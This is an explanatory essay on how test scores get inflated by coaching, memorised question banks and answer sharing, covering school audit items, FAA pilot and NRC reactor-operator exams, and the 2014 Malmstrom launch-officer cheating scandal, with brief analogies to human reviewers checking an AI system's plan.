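Preparing for an accountability test often teaches pupils something, as supporters of these tests point out, but the score can still rise by more than their learning across the whole subject justifies. In the example with ten topics, the preparation taught pupils a good deal about five of them, and three quarters of the rise in the score was still inflation.

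The same applies to a reviewer who has to pass a comprehension check on an AI system's plan. If the questions are always about backups and deadlines, and her manager drills her on both, she may well learn more about them. But a perfect score is still very weak evidence that she understands the rest of the plan.

### How predictable the tests were

Reallocation and coaching work only if teachers can guess what will be on the test. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked at individual questions from three states' mathematics and English tests given after No Child Left Behind, the US law that made such testing compulsory nationwide. A few of the states' learning standards typically accounted for a large share of the marks, and the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the test in previous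 years.

Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had concentrated on what they expected to be tested. That seems likely, but teachers may also spend more time on the most frequently tested standards because those are the most important. Changes over time are better evidence. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues describe a study by Shen, who found that schools improved more on questions that were easier to teach to, and that this was especially true of disadvantaged schools. In New York, black and Hispanic pupils had narrowed the gap with white pupils on the state mathematics test, and another study found that this was due to their progress on predictably tested standards. If those gains didn't extend to the rest of mathematics, scores were most misleading for the pupils accountability was most supposed to help.

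Some of this predictability is deliberate. A state that wants to compare this year's scores with last year's needs similar tests, and the easiest way to make them similar is to write close copies of old questions. Koretz and Béguin describe work at ETS, the company that wrote the SAT, on templates for producing near-identical questions. Test writers who lack time, money or imagination can also end up writing similar questions. This similarity makes scores comparable from year to year, but it also helps teachers inflate them.

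### Audit items in a live test

Comparing a state's test with NAEP is a crude way to detect inflation. NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year. Pupils may not try hard on NAEP because it doesn't count, and the two tests may leave out different pupils. Koretz and Béguin instead propose a self-monitoring assessment, a test that contains its own check for inflation. Most of its questions are of the usual kind, but some are audit items, designed to be different enough that preparing for the usual questions doesn't help with them. Pupils have the same reason to try on both kinds because they are in the same test.

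An audit item can cover important material that the test normally leaves out, or it can ask about the usual material in an unusual way. An audit item on Pythagoras's theorem might give pupils a calculator and ask for the longest side of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 4 and 7. The answer is the square root of 65, or about 8.06, which pupils can't work out from the 3:4:5 ratio.

There is some evidence that a change of style can matter this much. Koretz and Béguin cite an experiment with questions from the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. People generally found close copies of a question easier than questions that used the same mathematics in a different style.

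#### A worked example

Suppose a state includes audit items in its test from the first year, and pupils correctly answer the following shares of each kind of question.

| | Usual questions | Audit items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Fourth year | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Rise | 15 points | 5 points | 10 points |

The audit items were slightly harder to begin with, so the gap of 15 points in the fourth year isn't all inflation. The estimate is the amount by which the gap has grown:

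inflation = (75 − 60) − (60 − 55) = 10 points.

By this estimate, about two thirds of the apparent progress is inflation. The calculation assumes that pupils haven't prepared for the audit items and that a percentage point means the same on both kinds of question. If teachers have started preparing pupils for the audit items too, the estimate will be too low.

#### When to add the audit items

Audit items included from the first year provide a baseline, but their writers have to guess which patterns teachers will later exploit. Teachers also have time to become familiar with the items. A state can reduce that risk by preparing several sets at the start and using a different one each year.

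If the state waits a few years to add audit items, it can read the preparation books and aim the items at what teachers are doing. But it will have no baseline, because it won't know what the gap would have been before anyone prepared for the test. Suppose it finds a gap of 20 points in one school and 8 points in another in the fourth year. The first school's scores are probably more inflated than the second's, by about 12 points if the schools are otherwise similar, but the state can't tell how inflated either school's scores are.

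States usually keep scores comparable by repeating some old questions each year and treating better results on them as a sign that pupils know more. This doesn't solve the problem, because if teachers have prepared pupils for those questions, the inflation becomes part of the scale the state would use to judge how hard the audit items are.

One way around the problem is to give both kinds of question to pupils in another state, whose teachers have had no reason to prepare them for either. Koretz and Béguin warn that those pupils may not try. In one trial they knew of, most high-school students left the difficult open questions blank. Audit items are often open questions, so they would look harder than they are, and the state would underestimate its score inflation.

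### Three pilot studies in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tested the method in New York, where officials had already admitted that scores were misleading. Eighth-graders' average mathematics score on the state test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP score had over four years. The researchers wanted to find out whether audit items could detect this known inflation, and did not try to measure its size.

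The researchers first grouped several years of the state's questions by the standard each one tested, to look for omissions and repeated patterns. They then ran three studies with mathematics tests in three grades.

| Study | Where the audit items were | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six items in a separate trial of new questions | Small samples of pupils, who may not have tried hard |
| B | Up to four items in the live test | Very few audit items per pupil |
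| C | Questions in the live test on standards that the state had not tested before | The researchers didn't choose the items, which were all of one type |

The audit items could have been harder or easier than the usual questions, so the researchers couldn't treat the gap itself as inflation. They looked at whether the gap was larger for pupils whose teachers had the most reason to focus on the test, in particular "bubble students", who had scored just below the mark for proficiency the year before. Raising one of these pupils to proficiency improves a school's results, but helping a pupil far above or below the mark does not. Earlier research had found that bubble students made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on other tests.

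As the researchers had expected, the gap in many of the trials was larger for bubble students and in poorer schools. This gives some support to score inflation as the explanation, because a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions wouldn't obviously affect bubble students more than other students.

However, a number of the trials found nothing, possibly because the studies were small. With four audit items per pupil, one badly chosen item makes up a quarter of the audit score. Some audit items may also have been too similar to the usual questions, so that preparation helped with both. Koretz and colleagues concluded that researchers need to learn more about how to design audit items. For now, a large gap is a useful warning, but a small one doesn't show that scores are sound, because the method sometimes found nothing in a state whose scores were badly inflated. The same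 caution would apply to audit items in checks on AI plans.

### Could lax security explain the inflation?

Richard Phelps, an education researcher who defends standardised testing, thinks Koretz has the wrong explanation. In the Nonpartisan Education Review, he argues that high levels of score inflation come from lax test security, and that decades of experiments show that coaching has only "some modest effect". If he is right, states should secure their tests better and worry less about how teachers prepare students for them.

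Phelps relies partly on a scandal from the 1980s, when John Cannell, a doctor, found that almost every US state reported scores above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. In *Teaching to the Test: A Very Large Red Herring*, Phelps points out that Cannell himself mainly blamed dishonest educators and lax security. Most of the tests Cannell studied also had no consequences for pupils, so Phelps doubts that high stakes were responsible. But schools can be under pressure even when pupils are not. The district that Koretz's group studied in 1991 published its schools' scores, so newspapers and parents could compare the schools.

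That study also provides some evidence against Phelps's explanation. The children did about as well on a second version of the test, which had different questions and which the researchers administered themselves. If teachers had leaked that year's questions or corrected pupils' answer sheets, the children should have done noticeably worse on the second version. The group was small, and having just taken one version may have helped the children a little with the next, which could hide a small amount of cheating. But cheating large enough to produce a gap of six or seven months in mathematics should have been visible.

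In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps objects that this study doesn't identify the district or the tests. This is a weakness because nobody else can check the results or repeat the study in the same place. But the researchers had little choice. Many districts had refused to take part because of the political risk, and one withdrew weeks before testing despite a promise of secrecy. The findings from Kentucky and New York don't have this weakness.

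The modest effects of coaching are also weaker evidence than Phelps suggests. Much of the research concerns courses for college entrance exams such as the SAT. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues accept that studies of SAT coaching usually find smaller effects, but say these studies are less reliable because they have to adjust statistically for differences between students who took a course and students who didn't. More importantly, a school can spend years teaching the tested half of a subject at the expense of the other half, and studies of courses that last a few weeks can't show how much that raises scores.

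Phelps has a stronger point about comparisons between different tests. In another piece in the Nonpartisan Education Review, he criticises a study that compared Texas's state test with a commercial one. The researchers had relied on an older content comparison, which covered a different grade and an earlier Texas test. In that comparison, standards common to both tests accounted for only 61 percent of the questions. Pupils could easily improve more on one such test than on the other without any score inflation.

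Experts disagree about how much of a gap between the two tests to excuse on these grounds. A panel set up by NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state's test. Koretz and Béguin reject this, because a pupil who can do mathematics only in the format of the state's test hasn't learned what parents and officials think the score shows. Kentucky's mathematics gains from 1992 to 1994 would have met the panel's standard, even though they were four times as large as on NAEP. Its gains in fourth-grade reading would have failed even that standard.

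Cheating may still explain part of the inflation in Kentucky and elsewhere, because a comparison with NAEP can't distinguish leaked questions from well-rehearsed ones. Koretz and Béguin list cheating among the causes of inflation. Leaks and rehearsal need different remedies. Better security can keep teachers from seeing this year's questions, but they can still look at the last five years' questions and notice which topics never come up.

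## Question banks in the licensing of pilots and reactor operators

For roughly two decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published every question that could appear on its written tests for pilots, so candidates could see the questions beforehand. It has since stopped and now replaces questions regularly so that candidates can't rely on old ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the people who operate US nuclear reactors, also assumes that candidates can study old questions. It lets exam writers reuse them, but it requires some new ones and strictly limits contact between writers and candidates.

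Regulators require both pilots and reactor operators to take a practical test as well as a written one. Pilots fly with an examiner, and reactor operators deal with faults in a simulated control room.

### How pilots memorised the answers

Each candidate for a private pilot's licence answered 60 multiple-choice questions from a bank of 915. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reports that the FAA had published its question banks since the mid-1980s. Publishers sold books of the questions with the right answer next to each one, according to *No Easy Answers* (Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, 2003).

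Candidates could pass without reading the questions by memorizing flash cards with the FAA's question number on one side and the letter of the right answer on the other. Other tricks linked the answer to a word in the question. The answer to a flight-planning question about an airport called Addison was A. The answer to another, about a flight to Redbird, was 8 minutes, which a candidate could remember by picturing a red bird flying in a figure of eight. These tricks saved the most work on questions that otherwise needed a long calculation.

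The FAA's computers timed the candidates. In 2002, they took 73 minutes on average to finish the private pilot test, but the fastest finished in two minutes, or two seconds per question. Candidates took more than nine minutes on average to answer a question about how long a pilot could circle over a Colorado airport before leaving for another one, but one person answered it in six seconds.

A candidate who had given up and was clicking at random would also be fast. Casner and colleagues point out that some candidates may have learned the subject properly and then memorised the answers to save time. The times therefore suggest that people were memorising answers, but not that they lacked understanding.

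### Unseen questions for 48 student pilots

Casner and colleagues gave their own test to 48 student pilots, most of whom had just taken the real one, to find out what they understood. Some questions came straight from the FAA's bank, and others were bank questions with the options shuffled or the text lightly reworded. The researchers also gave some chart-reading and calculation questions new data, and wrote new questions about concepts the bank already covered. These last two kinds worked much like audit items.

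Shuffling and rewording made no difference, so the candidates weren't relying on answer letters or exact wording, at least for facts and concepts. But the average score on facts and concepts fell from 87.5 percent on published questions to 64.6 percent on new ones, which would be a failing score on the real test. On charts and calculations, it fell from 87.9 percent with the published data to 73.8 percent with new data.

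One of the new questions was about wing flaps, the movable panels that pilots extend for landing. The bank already had two questions about flaps, both with the answer that flaps allow a steeper descent without extra speed. The answer to the new question was that flaps allow safe flight at lower speeds during approach and landing. A candidate who understands how flaps work could probably answer it correctly, but one who has only learned to connect flaps with steep descents would have to guess.

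The fall in scores understates the difference in what the candidates knew, because each question had only three options and a guess would be right about a third of the time. By the rough formula used for the reading tests, the candidates knew the answers to about 81 percent of the published questions on facts and concepts but only about 47 percent of the new ones.

The new questions may have been harder than those in the bank. Three flight instructors agreed that they weren't, but a better check would have been to give both kinds to people who had never seen the bank, such as student pilots from another country. The participants also had little reason to work hard on unfamiliar questions, because the reward for that version of the test was a T-shirt. But if they did well only on questions that took no work, their scores on the real test were still poor evidence of understanding.

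Pilots have to memorise some of what they need to know. For example, one class of controlled airspace around airports normally extends to 2,500 feet above the ground, and a candidate couldn't work out that figure from theory. Casner and colleagues suggest that the bank should cover all such facts, so that candidates who memorise it at least learn them all. Publishing questions about such facts does much less harm than publishing calculation questions.

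### New questions in 2003 and 2011

In July 2003, the FAA removed the question numbers from its published questions and began shuffling the options on the test. It also released only a few examples of each kind of calculation and used different data in the real questions. The experiment best supports the use of different data, because new data had lowered scores and shuffling hadn't. But a test contains only a few calculations, each worth the same as any other question, so a candidate can guess on every calculation and still pass.

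The FAA stopped publishing its question databases in 2008, according to *Questions About FAA Questions*, a page from the online pilot school Gold Seal. Candidates kept using practice exams. The next big change came in February 2011, when the FAA added many new questions to the tests for flight instructors, flight engineers and airline transport pilots and changed their focus, according to AOPA's *President's Perspective*. The change surprised people, so the practice exams had evidently still resembled the real tests until then.

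AOPA's *Knowledge-test revisions surprise, scores suffer* reports that the FAA changed its Knowledge Test question banks without notice and that failure rates "dramatically increased". Wood (2011) reported in *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks* that the National Association of Flight Instructors asked the FAA to explain the changes or reverse them.

Many of the people taking these tests were experienced pilots, and one explanation for the failures is that they had been learning answers instead of theory. But the FAA had changed the topics as well as the questions, so someone who had studied the old topics properly could also have failed. AOPA complained that the FAA offered no detailed study guide, which left candidates to work out from practice exams what they were supposed to know.

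That complaint is reasonable, because candidates need to know which topics to study. The Society of Aviation and Flight Educators took up the issue in a survey, *Should the FAA notify the flight training industry before it makes changes* (2011). Notice of new topics would help people who want to learn them. Candidates don't need to know the questions, though, and announcing those too would recreate the original problem.

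Since then, the FAA has regularly revised its question bank, and it doesn't publish real questions (FAA, 2017). Its *What's New and Upcoming in Airman Testing* (2021) lists four dates in 2022, one per quarter, for introducing new or revised questions. According to Gold Seal's *FAA Knowledge Tests Are Changing*, a testing contract announced in 2020 was partly meant to prevent "question harvesting", in which companies that sell practice tests collect real questions. Replacing questions often limits how long a collected question stays useful, but it can't help when someone passes a question on the same week they see it.

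### What the flight examiner follows up

A pilot who passes the written test still has to take a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions on the ground and then flies with the candidate. The written test report lists codes for the topics of the questions the candidate got wrong. An instructor has to go over those topics with the candidate, and the examiner has to cover them in the practical test. Both can ask the candidate to explain the reasons for an answer.

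But the codes can't identify topics where the candidate answered correctly from memory. At the rates in Casner and colleagues' study, a candidate would get about eight of 60 published questions wrong, and the examiner would follow up on those eight. The same candidate would get about 21 of 60 unseen questions wrong, so memorising the bank hides more than half of the weak areas from the examiner. An examiner can ask about other topics too, but the written test doesn't help in choosing them.

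### How reactor operators qualify

The exam for reactor operators has three parts. The written paper has 75 multiple-choice questions, plus 25 more for candidates seeking a senior licence, which lets them direct other operators. In the walk-through, candidates carry out individual tasks, such as starting up or isolating a piece of equipment. In the simulator test, a crew works through two or three scenarios of 60 to 90 minutes each in a replica control room, responding to equipment failures.

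The rules are in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021). The current version, Revision 12, dates from 2021. In February 2026, the NRC was reviewing how well it worked, according to Anderson's *Operator Licensing Program Office Update* (2026). The NRC's slides for *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), from the same month, also list the wider regulations on operators' licences as due for revision.

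Since 1999, companies that run nuclear power plants have been able to write the exams for their own candidates, subject to the NRC's approval. The question writers therefore work for a company that wants its candidates to pass, which helps explain many of the rules.

#### Labelling and checking the questions

The writer of the written exam must record the source of each question. A bank question has already appeared on a training or licensing exam. A modified question is a bank question that the writer has changed enough that candidates shouldn't recognise it, and a new question isn't based on a bank question. Bank questions may make up at most 75 percent of the exam, or 56 of the 75 questions for an ordinary operator. At least eight questions must be new, and the rest are modified.

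For a question to count as modified, the writer has to change a relevant condition and at least one wrong option, or change the conditions so that one of the old wrong options becomes the right answer. Changing the number of the reactor unit doesn't count. The NRC also accepts other changes if its chief examiner agrees that recognising the question wouldn't give candidates the answer. Turning a wrong option into the right one is probably the best defence, because a candidate who repeats the old answer from memory will get the question wrong.

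Question writers also classify questions by the thinking they require. The lowest level is memory, such as recalling the pressure at which a pump starts. The next is comprehension, such as recognising how two systems affect each other, and the highest is analysis, such as predicting what a fault will do. Between 50 and 60 percent of the questions for ordinary operators must test more than memory.

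A worksheet for each question explains why the right answer is right and why each wrong option is plausible but incorrect. The NRC also gives question writers a list of cues to avoid, including most of those that test-wise students use. One example is a question about how long stored water would last at a plant that has lost its supply of cooling water. If the options are 15 minutes, 8 hours, 48 hours and 3 months, a candidate can reject the extremes without knowing the plant. The improved version offers 8, 24, 48 and 72 hours.

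The NRC also warns against copying sentences from training manuals, because people who remember the wording can answer without understanding the idea. Before anyone takes the exam, question writers should check whether someone could get a question right and still be unable to do the part of the job it is meant to test.

An important weakness of the labels is that a comprehension question keeps its label after its first use, even though it may work at a lower level once candidates can study it. The NRC confirmed this in its 2009 *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* document, in answer to a plant's question. At least 38 questions on the current exam must be above the memory level, but only eight of them have to be new. A candidate might answer most of the rest from memory, and the exam would still meet the standard.

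### Why the NRC dropped its limits on repeats

The NRC's earlier rules allowed up to 50 bank questions on a 100-question exam. No more than 25 could be exact repeats from the plant's last two licensing exams and its training quizzes. The 2001 edition of the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* raised the limit on bank questions to 75 percent and dropped the limit on repeats. It also clarified how to choose topics and questions at random.

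The NRC explained that random selection had made the limit on repeats unnecessary. Exam writers must draw topics at random from a national catalogue of what operators need to know and be able to do, then find or write questions that match. If several bank questions match a topic, they should normally choose among those at random too. Candidates then can't use last year's exam to tell which questions are more or less likely to appear this year. A limit on repeats can help candidates guess what is coming, because they know most of last year's questions won't come up again.

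Choosing exam topics at random also makes it harder for a plant to teach only what it expects the exam to cover, a practice called reallocation that inflated school test scores. Plants argued that the exam should follow their own training programmes, but the NRC refused. An exam writer may not reject a topic just because the plant never taught it.

Candidates can learn the whole bank even when exam questions are selected from it at random. The NRC treats all banks as open for study, and one plant's representative wrote that trainees generally see every question in the bank during the course.

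A candidate who has memorised the bank perfectly but understands nothing would probably pass an ordinary operator's paper with the maximum of 56 bank questions. The pass mark is 80 percent, or 60 questions, so she needs only four more marks from the 19 modified and new questions. With four options per question, she has about a 74 percent chance of getting at least four right by guessing. If the limit on bank questions were still 50 percent, she would need 23 marks from 38 modified and new questions and would have almost no chance.

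The result depends heavily on the 11 modified questions. If she recognises all of them and gives the old answers, and those answers are now wrong, she needs four of the eight new questions to pass, and her chance of passing falls to about 11 percent. Modified questions are therefore a much stronger defence than you would expect from their number, provided the changes alter the answers.

Few people could memorise a large bank perfectly, and someone who did would probably learn a good deal about reactors. The NRC doesn't control the size of the banks. A larger bank is harder to memorise, but exam writers can also more easily find an old question in it for every randomly chosen topic, so they may write fewer new ones.

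Under the current rule on predictability, a plant's exam practices should not let candidates predict or narrow down the exam's content, except as the NRC authorises. Staff may describe the exam's general structure, but they may not recommend one version of the bank over another, reveal how many tasks come from the bank, or tell candidates that one exam won't overlap with another. The rule is in section C.3 of the security chapter, ES-1.3. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) instead refers readers to ES-4.2, section B.6, which covers question labels and the use of reference material.

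### Keeping exam writers away from candidates

Anyone at the plant who learns details of an exam has to sign a security agreement and stop training the candidates, which includes teaching them in class, coaching them, supervising their on-the-job training and marking their ordinary quizzes. A candidate also shouldn't work a training shift under an operator who has seen the exam. Under a rule like this, the hospital manager who knew the questions in the comprehension check couldn't have briefed the reviewer on what it usually covers.

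Plants complained that the restrictions required extra staff, and asked whether the NRC could instead rely on instructors' integrity and the threat of legal penalties. The NRC declined because it considered the restrictions necessary for security and public confidence once plants could write the exams, which its own examiners and contractors used to write.

It also refused to let plants give the same tasks and scenarios to a second group the next day, even if the first group signed a confidentiality agreement. If the tasks are different each day, someone who breaks the agreement gives the second group little help.

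The rules are looser for operators who already have a licence. They take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years, and a plant may reuse questions for crews that take their exams at different times. According to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2021), inspectors look more closely if more than half of an exam's questions have appeared on other crews' exams. The inspectors check whether average scores rise from one crew to the next, which could mean that people are passing on the answers, and whether any crew did unexpectedly well. But if only one or two people in a crew have heard the answers, the average may not rise enough for anyone to notice.

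The NRC also tells inspectors to make sure a retake contains no questions from the exam the operator failed. Reusing them would inflate the result, even if the operator got them wrong the first time.

These measures protect best against accidental leaks. Plants have to take reasonable precautions, but the NRC doesn't require them to defend their exams against deliberate acts such as hacking. One plant asked whether a locked exam room could have removable ceiling tiles. The NRC replied that a locked door was probably enough during the exam writer's toilet breaks, but that the plant should consider locking the papers in a cabinet at night if someone could climb over the wall.

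Neither the FAA nor the NRC can tell from a correct written answer whether the candidate worked it out or remembered it. The FAA can see suspiciously fast answers, but a candidate who has memorised the bank can wait before clicking. The NRC can check where a question came from and who was allowed to see it, but not what a candidate has memorised or heard from a friend.

### What performance tests add

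In a simulator, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide which procedure applies and carry it out while the situation keeps changing, without a list of four possible faults to choose from. If she misreads a falling pressure, the next few minutes may become harder. A simulator comes closer than multiple-choice questions to testing the understanding a reviewer needs, because the operator must notice errors and predict what will happen.

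A performance test still needs a clear standard. The NRC gives the example of telling an operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This is inadequate as a test standard because an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would technically meet it. Examiners have to agree beforehand when a late response becomes a failure.

Examiners can also ask follow-up questions after a walk-through task. Under the rules the NRC described in 2009, they could fail a candidate on that task because of her answers even if she had completed every critical step. The examiner had to justify the decision, and two senior colleagues had to agree. Examiners could therefore fail someone who had learned a sequence of actions without understanding the system.

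According to the same document, some people who failed the written exam did quite well on the operating test, and others did the reverse. The NRC had not analysed how closely the two sets of results matched. Some of the difference may be chance, but some people probably know the theory without being able to use it under pressure, or can run familiar procedures without knowing much about why they work. Using both tests gives the regulator a chance to catch either problem.

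However, performance tests cover far less material. A written exam can cover 75 topics in a few hours, while two or three scenarios might involve only a few faults. The NRC also tells candidates that any wrongly set switch will have a tag or other marking and that examiners won't secretly move switches during a scenario. This is fair to the candidates, but the test can't show whether they would notice a colleague's unmarked mistake.

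Simulator tests can leak too. Many simulators save snapshots automatically, keep lists of the faults instructors have programmed, or show the plant's condition on screens elsewhere in the building. Someone who sees this information can learn which faults to expect and practise the right responses until they appear skilled.

Even without a leak, candidates can rehearse common tasks. The FAA publishes the manoeuvres it expects pilots to fly, which is sensible because people learn to fly by practising them. But a candidate can become good at the standard manoeuvres and still be unable to handle a problem unlike any of them.

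The NRC uses alternate-path tasks as a partial remedy. In these tasks, the normal method fails partway through and the operator has to find another way to finish. If an exam writer changes an ordinary task in this way, the NRC counts it as a different test item. An operator who has only memorised the steps may start well but will have trouble when a valve doesn't open and the next step depends on it.

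## Shared answers among US missile launch officers

The US Air Force officers who would launch the country's land-based nuclear missiles also take written and simulator tests, and in 2013 they took them far more often than reactor operators do. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sending each other answers to the written tests. Most of them could probably have passed without help, but their careers depended on perfect scores.

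### A pass mark of 90 and a target of 100

Launch officers, or missileers, are usually 22 to 27 years old and work 24-hour shifts in underground control centres. About 500 of them worked at three bases, each responsible for 150 missiles.

Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, described the tests in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Missileers took three a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90 percent to pass. Those who failed had to retrain and pass a retest before returning to duty.

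These tests were meant for training, and a separate annual evaluation decided whether officers were qualified. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said in the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing in the Pentagon Briefing Room* (2014) that scores were the main factor and sometimes the only one. NPR's *To Stop Cheating, Nuclear Officers Ditch The Grades* quotes a lieutenant whose superiors had told him that a score of 90 would make him "a D student".

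Commanders had little besides test scores to compare. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) points out that nothing noticeable happens on a shift when a crew does everything right.

Perfect scores were an unrealistic target even for good officers. Suppose an officer has a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly, close to the average score that Wilson later reported for the whole force. She would pass about 94 percent of her tests but get a perfect score on only about one in five. She would get three perfect scores in the same month about once every eight years. An officer who has the answers can get three every month. Campbell's law therefore applies to individual careers as well as to schools, because a commander who promotes the people with the best scores will tend to promote those who cheat.

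### Answers found during a drug investigation

The Air Force discovered the answer sharing by accident while investigating drug use by two young officers at a base in California, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Messages on their phones led investigators to other officers at six more bases, including Malmstrom, where the investigators found test answers on launch officers' phones.

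Investigators first found evidence that one officer had sent answers to 16 others in August and September 2013. They later found signs of cheating from November 2011 to November 2013, centred on four officers. The officers shared answers in text messages and photographs, one of which showed a classified answer. Some people cheated once, and others may have cheated many times.

The number of officers implicated kept changing, partly because officials counted people who knew about the cheating and didn't report it.

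| When or where the number appeared | Officers | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement, January 2014 | 34 | One sender, 16 recipients and 17 who admitted at least knowing about it |
| Briefing on 30 January 2014 | 92 | Everyone then suspected of cheating or of knowing about it |
| Investigators' report, February 2014 | 79 | Those against whom the allegations held up, out of 88 cases reviewed |
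| Briefing on 27 March 2014 | 100 | Everyone implicated by then, including nine whom the investigators cleared |
| Fujii-Takamoto's thesis, 2016 | 89 | Apparently the 79 plus ten whose cases the criminal investigators had kept |

None of these figures counts only people who cheated, since even the 79 include officers who only knew about the cheating. Fujii-Takamoto describes 89 as the number implicated in cheating, which seems to be those 79 plus ten people whose cases were still open.

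The best available estimate of how many cheated comes from Wilson, who thought on 30 January that about 40 of the 92 were directly involved. Malmstrom had about 190 missileers, so on those figures roughly one in five had cheated and more than a quarter had known and kept quiet. Both shares could be wrong, because the investigation hadn't finished when Wilson spoke.

James thought things might have gone very differently if one person had spoken up. A few days after her January briefing, the Navy announced that about 30 people at a reactor training site in South Carolina had allegedly cheated on a written exam. That case became known because a sailor reported it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Systemic Problems* (2014).

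### Why officers thought help was acceptable

The Air Force's investigators concluded that commanders had demanded perfect scores while "tacitly condoning" help for junior officers who might not get them. In the investigators' survey of missileers, 60.2 percent agreed at least to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour, and another 10.4 percent didn't answer that question.

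The investigators also concluded that no commander had known about the specific forms of cheating at Malmstrom. Both findings could be correct, because a commander might know that experienced officers helped new ones on tests without knowing that anyone was texting answers. The survey took place after the scandal became public, which may have made officers more willing to blame their leaders.

Some features of the tests encouraged this kind of help. Missileers worked in crews but took the tests individually, and a new deputy had to answer the same questions as an experienced crew commander. Fujii-Takamoto reports that this pressured crew commanders to help their deputies. Senior leaders took each test as a group beforehand to check that it was fair, but to the crews this looked like leaders helping one another. Leaders also did little to supervise the classroom because they thought their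 presence would be disruptive, and officers had their phones with them in the testing areas.

Focus groups at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where missileers trained before going to their first base, indicated that instructors had "conditioned some students to expect help on tests". The instructors had also told them to expect pressure to score 100 percent. One of these groups had 15 trainees, so the finding doesn't show how many instructors did this. But a trainee who learns from an instructor to expect help could reasonably conclude that sharing answers is normal.

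Three quarters of the accused officers were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that the lieutenants had probably adopted standards they found when they arrived. Former officers also told NPR that launch officers had cheated at F.E. Warren, a base in Wyoming.

The Air Force said it had found no evidence of cheating outside Malmstrom. When reporters asked whether it had examined phones at the other bases, Wilson replied that it had gone where the evidence led. The Air Force had asked every missileer about compromised tests, but officers had reason to deny knowing anything. It removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, and the base's missile commander resigned.

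### The retest

Within about two days of the announcement, the Air Force gave launch officers at all three missile bases a new test written at a higher headquarters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers took it and 21 failed, a pass rate of 95.6 percent. A Pentagon spokesman said this was in line with historical averages.

The 34 officers already under suspicion didn't take the retest because the Air Force had suspended them. They included the first known sender and his 16 recipients, so the results provide no direct evidence about the officers most strongly implicated at the time. Wilson nevertheless said later that the Air Force had tested "100 percent of the crew force", and that this proved the officers hadn't needed to cheat to pass.

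The other 58 of the 92 probably did take it, because the Air Force seems to have suspended them only later. If all 58 took it, at least 37 passed, since only 21 people in the whole force failed.

The retest could also have leaked, because officers took it at different times. Garamone, in *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*, reports that 97 of the first 100 officers passed. That leaves 354 passes among the other 372, or about 95 percent. If the first group had shared the questions, the later group should have done better, but it did slightly worse. As with the NRC's comparisons between crews, however, a leak to only a few people might not show up in the pass rates.

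Most missileers therefore seem to have known enough to pass honestly. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigation team, writes in *A year later* that none of the officers cheated in order to pass, but that is probably too strong. If 4 or 5 percent of officers fail each test and everyone takes three tests a month, an average officer will fail about once every seven or eight months. Having the answers would prevent those failures as well as give her a perfect score. If most of the failures came from a smaller group of weak officers, they had even more to gain from cheating.

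#### What was the test for?

At the January briefing, a reporter asked what the point of the test was if widespread cheating on it had no effect on the mission. James didn't really answer the question. She said that the retest had given her confidence in the officers, and that the suspensions did have an effect because the suspended officers' colleagues had to work extra shifts.

The test was supposed to find the few officers who didn't know enough. Suppose that 96 out of 100 officers would pass honestly and the other four would fail. If all 100 have the answers and get perfect scores, a commander who assumes that any one of them is competent will be right 96 times out of 100, which is as often as he would be without a test. The false-pass rate is 100 percent, because all four officers who should fail will pass.

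If only some officers cheat, using the scores to decide whom to promote can be worse than choosing at random. An honest officer who knows the material well and scores 95 will rank below someone who doesn't know it and copied every answer.

Passing the tests without cheating didn't show that an officer could do the job. Many missileers told the investigators that the tests rewarded finding minor details in manuals and should measure something closer to their work. Evidence from more practical tests was mixed. Minot, a base in North Dakota, took 17 launch officers off duty in April 2013 after a poor but passing grade in crew operations, yet inspectors there found no errors in 12 simulator evaluations in January 2014. Malmstrom failed an inspection in August 2013. The Air Force then sent an officer to improve the base's security forces, which suggests that the launch crews weren't the main problem.

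### The move to pass-fail tests

The Air Force kept the 90 percent pass mark but stopped recording scores. It also moved test writing from the individual bases to the headquarters above them and changed how the tests were supervised.

Lowther reports that the monthly tests were later replaced by an extra monthly simulator session, in which officers could make mistakes without being taken off duty. By March 2015, crews were taking tests quarterly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Force Improvements* (2015). Their performance reports no longer gave an average test score and instead described their work in the field and in the simulator.

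Pass-fail tests remove the main reason for competent officers to cheat, since someone who would score 95 gains nothing from scoring 100. But an officer who would fail with an 85 has as much reason to cheat as before. Fewer officers should therefore share answers, but those who still want them will mostly be the people the test is meant to catch. They may find answers harder to get if their colleagues no longer need them, and those colleagues may be more willing to report them. A hospital that used quiz scores to decide which of its reviewers to promote would also encourage cheating, and could reduce it by making the quiz pass-fail.

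Some of the pressure may have moved to the simulator. NPR reported in 2014 that simulator performance would count for more in promotions. Simulator exercises are harder to share by text message, but they can also leak, as they have at nuclear plants.

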